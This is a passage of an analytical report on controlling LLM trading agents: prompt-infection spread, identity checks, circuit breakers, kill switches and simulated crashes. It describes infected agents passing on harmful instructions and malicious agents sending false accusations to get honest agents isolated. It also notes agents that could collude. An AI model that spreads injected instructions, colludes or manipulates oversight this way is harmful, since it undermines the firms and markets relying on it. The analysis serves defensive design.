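If agents have to prove who they are, an outsider can't pose as the firm's risk manager, and the firm can trace a harmful message to its sender and cancel that agent's access. The firm can also label text that comes from another agent, so the recipient doesn't mistake it for instructions from its owner. Lee and Tiwari proposed such labels after their early Prompt Infection experiments, and *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, says the labels significantly reduce spread.

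An infected agent keeps its real identity, so it can still pass identity checks. If the research agent at an investment fund saves a harmful instruction and passes it on, the trading agent can correctly verify the sender and still become infected. The agents that attacked Hugging Face really were OpenAI's. Identity checks therefore work best against impostors, and when a genuine agent is infected, they mainly help with the clean-up afterwards.

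Impostors may also be hard to recognise automatically. The detector in *Sentinel Agents* labelled only 8 of 50 identity attacks correctly and misclassified most of the others as prompt injection. A system that used those labels to choose between isolating an agent and cancelling stolen credentials would often make the wrong choice.

### When honest agents get excluded

An attacker could cause honest agents to be isolated. Several of the better defences encourage agents to warn one another, and a malicious agent can send false warnings. Other agents may then join in, as they did with the invented accusation on Microsoft's test platform. If three accusations were enough to isolate an agent, an attacker with three accounts could remove honest agents one at a time. In a market, the most profitable target might be an agent that buys when prices fall too far.

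INFA-Guard creates a similar risk because it treats an infected agent's neighbours as suspect. Those neighbours are more likely to be infected, since infections spread between neighbours, but the most exposed one may be an honest agent whose job is to read everything, such as one that checks other agents' work.

A firm can reduce the danger of false accusations by treating an accusation only as a reason to inspect the accused agent's own messages and files. It can also make the first isolation short and easy to reverse. Both precautions slow the response to a real attack, so the firm has to decide whether isolating a healthy agent or responding late to an infected one would do more harm.

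### Networks that cross company boundaries

The defences described so far assume that somebody can see the network and disconnect any agent in it. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. In the first, one organisation governs every agent and can act alone. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. From the first situation to the third, the available controls become harder for any one company to use alone.

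A network of trading agents can fall into all three. A broker can disconnect its own customers' agents but can't see messages sent elsewhere. An exchange sees orders but not the instructions behind them. A company that supplies a model may see the inputs to its own model but not to a rival's.

A firm that monitors only its own agents can mistake a growing outbreak for one that is dying out. Suppose each infected agent at either of two firms infects, on average, 0.8 agents at its own firm and 0.5 at the other. Each firm counts only the infections among its own agents, so it measures an R of 0.8 and expects the infection to die out. But each infected agent infects 1.3 others in total, so the outbreak grows. It would stop growing if both firms protected about 23% of their agents, but neither has a reason to do so while its own figures look safe.

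The firms could share reports of infections and agree on who may disconnect whom, which is easier in a market with common rules than on the open internet. Reid and colleagues say that single organisations, and voluntary groups of them, cannot close some of these gaps. They also list identity standards for agents among the missing pieces that other controls depend on.

### Why isolation doesn't stop a falling price

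Blocking every message between the agents would still leave them connected through the market. The trading agents in the FARSIGHT simulation sent one another no messages, so protecting them against infection would not have prevented any of the crashes they caused.

To isolate a trading agent properly, its broker has to block new orders and cancel those still waiting at the exchange. If the broker closes only the agent's message channels, the agent can keep selling and may miss a correction or an instruction from its owner to stop. Blocking its orders prevents further sales but doesn't undo the fall in price that earlier sales caused, and other agents may already be selling because of it.

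The broker must also decide what to do with the shares that isolated agents still hold. Selling the holdings of hundreds of agents at once would cause the mass sale the broker was trying to prevent. Freezing the accounts avoids this but leaves the owners unable to sell if the bad news turns out to be true. Neither choice stops healthy agents at other brokers from selling as prices fall, which requires a control on trading itself, such as a halt.

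## Where to halt trading

A halt can stop one agent, all the agents at one broker, trading in one stock, or the whole market. A narrow halt harms few people if it is a mistake, but it can't stop sales from elsewhere. A wide halt stops every seller, but also every buyer, including those whose purchases might have ended the fall in prices.

| Level | What the operator can see | What a halt stops | What it can miss |
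|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The agent's orders, position and reasoning | One agent | Sales by all other agents |
| Broker | The orders and holdings of its own customers | One account, or all of the broker's agents | Sales through other brokers |
| Exchange | All orders in a stock, but not the reasons for them | Trading in that stock | Falls that stay inside the limit |
| Whole market | A share index | Trading in all shares | A crash in one stock |

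### The rules in force

Brokers already have to limit what conventional trading programs can do. In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 (2010) applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. According to Wang and Saxena, its main requirement is that brokers block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. Brokers must also reject orders whose price or size suggests a mistake, and must control these checks themselves instead of leaving them to customers.

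The rule was already in force when Knight Capital's software went wrong in 2012, and the SEC later fined the firm $12 million for breaking it. The rule's checks also apply to each customer separately. If 400 agents each sell 300 shares at $100, each order is worth $30,000 and may pass every check, but together such orders always crashed the simulated market.

The European Union's RTS 6 technical standards cover investment firms that trade by algorithm. Each firm must have a kill functionality, which lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client responsible for each order. If an algorithm repeats a strategy more than a set number of times, the firm's system must disable it until a member of staff turns it back on. But the firm decides whether to use the kill functionality, and the standards don't generally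 bind a private customer who connects an agent to a brokerage account.

None of the seven code releases that Wang and Saxena examined enforces a loss limit or a position limit outside the LLM. One design, QuantAgent, has a stop-loss in its paper but not in its code. Wang and Saxena conclude that these designs fall below the standard already set for older algorithms. If somebody connected one of these designs to a real account, the broker's checks would still apply, so the missing limits matter most for orders too small for the broker to block. Wang and Saxena also cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer, in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures.

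At the exchange level, the American rule for single stocks is called Limit Up-Limit Down. It sets a band around the stock's average price over the previous five minutes and bars trades outside it. For most of the day, the band is 5% either way for large stocks priced above $3 and 10% for most smaller stocks above that price. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes.

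The market-wide circuit breakers depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close. A fall of 7% stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15. These two halts don't apply after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day.

Regulators introduced the single-stock band and the current market-wide levels after the Flash Crash of 2010, when the older breakers, which required a fall of at least 10%, did not trigger. But a crash like those in Wang and Saxena's simulated market would not trigger a market-wide breaker. If a stock makes up 1% of the index, a 10% fall in its price lowers the index by only 0.1%.

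### What stopped the simulated crashes

Wang and Saxena added several controls to their simulated market, separately and together. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 agents that followed DeepSeek's measured decisions.

| Control | After the false report | During the sale of 120,000 shares | During the 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market without agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
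| 400 agents, no control | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Single-stock pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Second news source required | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Position and loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Order freeze with both limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All of these except the single-stock pause | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The **order freeze** blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price falls by more than a set threshold within 60 seconds. The threshold is three standard deviations of the price's normal one-minute change, or roughly 20 cents with the simulation's settings. One agent selling its 300 shares in a calm market lowers the price by 12 cents, so two sales close together can trigger the freeze. After the false report, the freeze therefore begins while most of the agents still hold their shares.

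The freeze works because ordinary software applies it without waiting for the LLM's output. If that output took four minutes, the other agents could finish selling first. An attacker might also be able to write messages that get the model to keep trading, but such messages have no effect on a rule whose only input is prices.

Faster models, deciding every 60 seconds, made the 2010-sized crash about twice as deep when there were no controls. The freeze and the limits kept the crash at 9.2%, the same as in a market without agents.

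**Loss limits.** A second control capped each agent's position at 300 shares and stopped the agent from trading once it had lost 3% of a full position. A full position was worth $30,000 at the starting price of $100, so an agent holding one had to stop after losing $900, when the price reached about $97. This explains why the average fall after the false report was 3.6%. Still, 6% of those runs ended in a flash crash, because many agents sold before any of them reached the limit. The limit worked better in the 2010-sized crash, where an outside seller pushed the agents into losses first.

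An ordinary stop-loss also acts when a position has lost a set amount, but it sells the position. With stop-losses at the same 3% level, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first agents to reach the limit sold, which pushed others to their limits, and they sold too. If all 400 agents sold their 120,000 shares in the same second, the price would fall by $48 at the simulation's lowest price impact and by much more at higher price impact.

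The order freeze did not help against the stop-losses, because their orders bypassed it. With both in place, the 2010-sized crash turned into a collapse in all 150 runs. These collapses are probably larger than real ones would be, since real investors choose different stop-loss levels and other buyers might appear at half price. But a safety feature that protects one customer can become dangerous when hundreds of agents use it in the same stock. In Kohli's simulation of savings accounts, rules that sold after losses also deepened market falls.

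The false report had no effect when agents had to confirm it with a second source before acting, because no second source existed. The check did not help with the other two shocks, in which agents reacted to prices. It also has to work for nearly every agent. When it failed for a random half of 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs, about as often as with 200 unprotected agents. No run crashed once the freeze and the limits were added, even with the check still failing for half the agents.

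A check would have to test the claim itself, because a trusted source can publish a falsehood, as in the Emulex and AP hoaxes, and a second outlet may just copy the first.

The false report never triggered a single-stock pause in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents, and the four historical hoaxes never triggered one in another 1,500 runs. The price band used to trigger a pause follows the average price over five minutes. The agents sold over about four minutes, so the band moved down with the price.

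Suppose a stock falls steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes. The last five minutes contain one minute at $100 and four minutes at an average of $96, so the five-minute average is $96.80. The lower edge of the band is 5% below that, at $91.96, so the $92 price is still just inside it. If the stock fell at $8 a minute instead, the average would have little time to fall, and the band would stop the price at about $94.70.

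A sudden fall can therefore trigger the pause when a slower fall of the same size does not. In the 2010-sized crash, trading paused twice per run on average, which limited the fall to 12.9%. Wang and Saxena gave their stock the 5% band for large stocks, although they compare its market to a thinly traded stock's. Many thinly traded stocks have a 10% band, which would be even less likely to stop the selling.

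### False halts in calm hours

The order freeze reacts so early that it also stops harmless trading. In an hour without a shock, it halted trading an average of 0.6 times among 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times among 400 Gemini agents. Gemini agents often bought after small falls, and their own trades moved the price enough to trigger the freeze. Luna agents did not trade in a calm hour.

Since each freeze lasts ten minutes, the DeepSeek agents spent about six minutes of a calm hour unable to trade, and the Gemini agents about 24. At that rate, an American trading day of six and a half hours would include about four halts for DeepSeek and 16 for Gemini. A saver who trades once a month would hardly notice, but 16 halts a day would seriously restrict an agent that is supposed to buy when other people sell.

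When Wang and Saxena raised the trigger from three standard deviations to five, false halts fell to 0.2 an hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. With both the looser trigger and the limits in place, the deepest falls stayed within 1.5 percentage points of those in a market without agents. The looser trigger looks like the better choice for DeepSeek agents because it removes two thirds of the false halts with little loss of protection.

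The position limit also reduced trading in calm hours. With the freeze and a limit of 300 shares, Gemini agents traded 4.1% of their holdings per calm hour, down from 9.8%. The limit was the main reason, because the agents already owned 300 shares and could not buy more. Their trading returned to 9.8% when the limit was 600 shares.

These tests make a good case for halts at the agent or broker, but the simulated freeze covers every LLM agent at once. In a real market, each broker or developer would have to adopt it. If only half of 400 agents had a freeze, the other 200 would probably still crash the market in most runs, because 200 agents were enough to do so alone. A broker that adopted the freeze by itself would therefore keep its customers from selling at the bottom, but it wouldn't protect them from the fall in prices.

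The freeze also leaves value traders free to buy, and their buying brings the price back to $100. If some of them were LLM agents too, a freeze on all agents would stop them from buying just when it was needed. A rule that blocked only sales would avoid this, but it would delay owners who need to sell.

### The case against breakers

The main economic objection to circuit breakers is that people who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the price seems to be drawn towards the level that triggers the halt. In Avanidhar Subrahmanyam's 1994 theoretical model of the effect, traders who fear that a halt will lock them out trade earlier than they otherwise would, which can make prices more volatile and the halt more likely.

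Suppose an investor needs cash today and can sell a share for $94.50 now. She expects to get $95.50 this afternoon if the market stays open. If it closes early, she will miss a payment, which costs her $5 per share. Let p be the chance of an early close. By waiting, she gains $1 with a chance of 1 − p and loses $5 with a chance of p, so she should sell now if

5p > 1 − p

or if p is above one sixth, about 17%. Her sale pushes the price closer to the level that closes the market, which raises p for everyone else. Investors who would have waited at 15% may then sell too. The investors in *Ex Machina*, the study of fund withdrawals, faced a similar choice, because what each should do depended on how many others they expected to leave.

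The best-known real example is China's in January 2016. On January 4, the authorities introduced a breaker that halted the stock market for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index fell 5% and closed it for the day if the index fell 7%. The index hit both limits that day. It hit both again on January 7, ending trading about half an hour after the market opened. On both days, the index fell from the first limit to the second within minutes of the market reopening. The authorities suspended the breaker after four trading days.

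That pattern fits the magnet effect well. However, investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. Nobody can observe how far the index would have fallen without the breaker. The two limits were also only two percentage points apart, so after the first halt, everyone knew that a small further fall would stop them from trading until the next day.

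The American levels are further apart, and the evidence there is more favourable. The S&P 500 fell to the 7% limit on four days in March 2020. Trading stopped for 15 minutes each time, and the index did not reach the 13% limit on any of those days, although it closed 12% down on March 16. A much shorter halt may have helped during the Flash Crash. CFTC and SEC staff jointly reported that the futures exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds, after which its price stabilised and began to recover.

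None of these episodes had a comparison market without a breaker, so they can't settle the question. Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing also find a magnet effect in a more recent model, and they report market data that support it. In their model, a breaker harms investors when it blocks trades they need to share risk and helps them when it blocks irrational speculation, so it can leave them better or worse off overall. Breakers seem easiest to defend when the halt is short and the next limit is far away.

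AI agents could make the magnet effect stronger. An agent can read the exchange's rules, calculate how close the price is to a limit and sell within seconds, and thousands of agents running on the same model might do the same calculation. Wang and Saxena's simulation can't show whether agents would behave this way, because its agents' decisions came from prompts that did not mention a coming halt. Researchers could test this with little extra work by repeating the prompts with the halt rule included.

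The rush before an order freeze should be smaller than before a market-wide breaker, because the freeze begins after a fall of about 0.2%, before an agent that takes four minutes to decide can react. Faster agents could still try to act before the freeze. A broker could make that harder by varying the trigger slightly and not publishing it, though customers would then find the halts less predictable.

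The other objection is that a halt traps people who need to sell. Wang and Saxena tested part of this objection in their runs where the bad news was true. With the freeze and the limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the stock's new value. Without them, it fell far below that value, and owners lost more.

That answers the objection for an owner who can wait, but not for one who needs cash that afternoon, because the simulation doesn't model a need for cash. The answer also relies on value traders who always know the stock's true value and stand ready to buy. For an owner who needs cash, a halt at the broker has an advantage over one at the exchange. The broker can freeze the agent and still let its owner place an order by hand, whereas nobody can sell when the exchange halts the stock.

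### The Bank of England's position

The Bank of England has discussed a market-wide halt for faulty AI more openly than most authorities, but it has not proposed a rule. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden said that central banks could explore whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also raised the possibilities that markets might already be resilient enough and that developers could build public policy goals into the aims of trading agents.

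She argued for considering such measures because good controls inside each firm might not be enough. Agents that respond similarly to the same trigger could amplify a fall even if each firm used its own model well. Authorities would then need ways to observe and contain the agents' combined behaviour. She also thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to approve everything an agent does.

The Bank's concern has grown over about a year. Jonathan Hall is an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system. In October 2025, he told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, according to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He said that if the Bank became concerned, it would tend to speak first to the firms involved and then to regulators. That may work for a problem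 that builds over months, but the simulated agents finished selling in minutes.

By April 2026, the Bank was rejecting a parliamentary committee's complaint that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that Breeden promised tests focused on herding that could amplify sales in a stressed market. Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reports that Hall warned in November that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, the presence of traders willing to buy and sell near the current price. The threat to liquidity bears most directly on halts, because a breaker can stop sales but can't make anyone buy when trading resumes.

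Later that month, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control both single agents and groups of interacting agents. The Financial Policy Committee still regards the use of agents in the most important financial functions as limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. In a letter of October 28, the British finance ministry also asked the committee to consider risks from agentic applications, according to Legal 500's *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee* (2026).

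The Bank is gathering evidence through Project Logos, a simulation it is building with Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) says that LLM agents will act as portfolio managers in a simulated market, where central banks can observe them. The project began in June 2026, and Business Quarter reported in November that it was continuing.

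A poster for BIS's *Project Logos* lists comparisons between LLM agents and simpler programs that follow fixed rules. The researchers also want to find out what makes agents behave alike, whether they amplify stress, and which interventions change their behaviour. The comparison with simpler programs could be especially useful for policy, because if those programs caused equally deep crashes, regulators would have little reason to write a halt rule only for AI.

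### What a kill switch for AI agents would have to detect

A kill switch stops one agent, or all agents of a kind, from trading and cancels their open orders. An ordinary circuit breaker halts trading for everyone, but a market-wide kill switch for AI agents would let people and older programs keep trading. That would reduce the harm to people who need to sell, but the switch would first have to identify which orders come from AI agents.

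It would also have to establish whether the agents are making the fall worse. Suppose traders want to sell 500 shares of a stock each second and buy 400, so sales exceed purchases by 100. If agents account for 300 of the sales and 100 of the purchases, switching them off leaves 200 sales and 300 purchases, and the price recovers. If agents account for 100 of the sales and 300 of the purchases, switching them off leaves 400 sales and 100 purchases, which triples the excess of sales and makes the crash worse. An operator who knows only that agents are active in the stock can't tell these cases apart.

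It is also hard to tell from the price alone why it fell. A fall of 8% in four minutes might come from a false report, a compromised model or true news. If the news is true, a halt might still prevent the price from falling too far, but it should end once people have had time to read the news. If a model has been compromised, the operator should keep the agents that use it off until somebody has repaired the model.

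Different kinds of bad behaviour may also produce different patterns of market stress. Zheng (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained three kinds of trading program on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. Programs that followed the crowd produced the most frequent but shortest periods of stress, while manipulators produced the fewest but longest. A breaker triggered by sudden falls might therefore catch a herd and miss a manipulator. Zheng argues for rules suited to each kind of behaviour instead of one volatility limit for everyone. The study is a pilot, and its programs were not LLMs but learned by trial and error, so the pattern may not hold for LLM agents that trade shares.

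No single organisation is well placed to operate the switch:

- An exchange can stop orders immediately, but it usually doesn't know which of them an LLM produced.
- A broker such as Robinhood knows which of its accounts are for agents, but it can't see agents at other brokers.
- A company that supplies a model can cut off access to it everywhere. That would also disable agents that have nothing to do with trading, and it would leave orders already at the exchange in place.
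- A regulator could order all of them to act, but European firms, for example, have until the next working day to report their trades to it.

A workable arrangement would probably divide the job among brokers, exchanges and a regulator. Brokers would label agents' orders and keep a switch to halt their own customers' agents, exchanges would watch the combined flow of labelled orders, and the regulator would set the conditions for a halt beforehand. In a fast crash, the halt would have to be automatic because four minutes is too short for a committee to meet. The regulator could still decide when to let the agents trade again.

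*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, suggests that withdrawing an agent's access to payment systems such as Visa or SWIFT could work as a kill switch. This could stop a malicious agent from moving stolen money, but it would come too late in a crash, because an agent that already holds shares can sell them without first making a payment. The post also raises the possibility of mandatory registration, which could be more useful in a crash because it would create the list of agents needed for a trading halt.

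The most basic missing figure is the proportion of trading that agents carry out. Business Quarter reports an October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, another British regulator. Among firms that answered the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These are percentages of firms across all financial services, so they don't measure how many shares agents trade or hold.

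In *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reports that professional traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. If they are right, there is still time to build the labels and records before large firms hand much of their trading to agents. But agents already trade in private customers' accounts, and the same records would have to cover them.

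Labels would also need more detail. The European rules let a firm trace an order to an algorithm, but two algorithms with different names may run on the same LLM and read the same news feed. To spot common exposure, an operator would need to know each algorithm's model, model version and main data sources. An attacker could leave the label off, so brokers would also have to look for unlabelled accounts that trade like agents.

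Brokers may not want to share such records, which reveal customers' positions and strategies. Kohli's paper on savings accounts describes a private breaker that would respond to the agents' combined behaviour without pooling client data. Enforcing the cap on combined trading that Kohli tested requires knowing the total, but not what each client or broker contributed.

Cryptographers have a standard way to calculate such a total. Suppose agents at brokers A, B and C want to sell $40 million, $25 million and $10 million of stock. Each pair of brokers agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its figure and the other subtracts.

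| Broker | True figure | Secret numbers | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | + 100 + 60 | 200 |
| B | 25 | − 100 + 30 | −45 |
| C | 10 | − 60 − 30 | −80 |
| Total | 75 | 0 | 75 |

The secret numbers cancel out, so the exchange learns that agents want to sell $75 million in total, but it can't work out any broker's share from the reported figures. If the limit is $50 million, it can tell all three brokers to spread the sales over a longer period.

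An exchange can also use the totals to tell how similarly the agents trade. If 10,000 agents act independently and each one's daily trades vary by about $1,000 around zero, most of the trades cancel out, and the total typically varies by about $100,000. If the correlation between the agents is 0.48, the figure Kohli took from Ross and colleagues, the total varies by about $6.9 million. The exchange could therefore notice that agents had started to act together without having to see individual accounts.

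This method depends on brokers reporting honestly and on time. If broker B's system fails and sends no report, the other brokers' secret numbers no longer cancel, so a real system would need a backup for missing reports. A compromised broker could also report invented sales to trigger a halt, and the secret numbers that protect its customers would make the false figure hard to trace.
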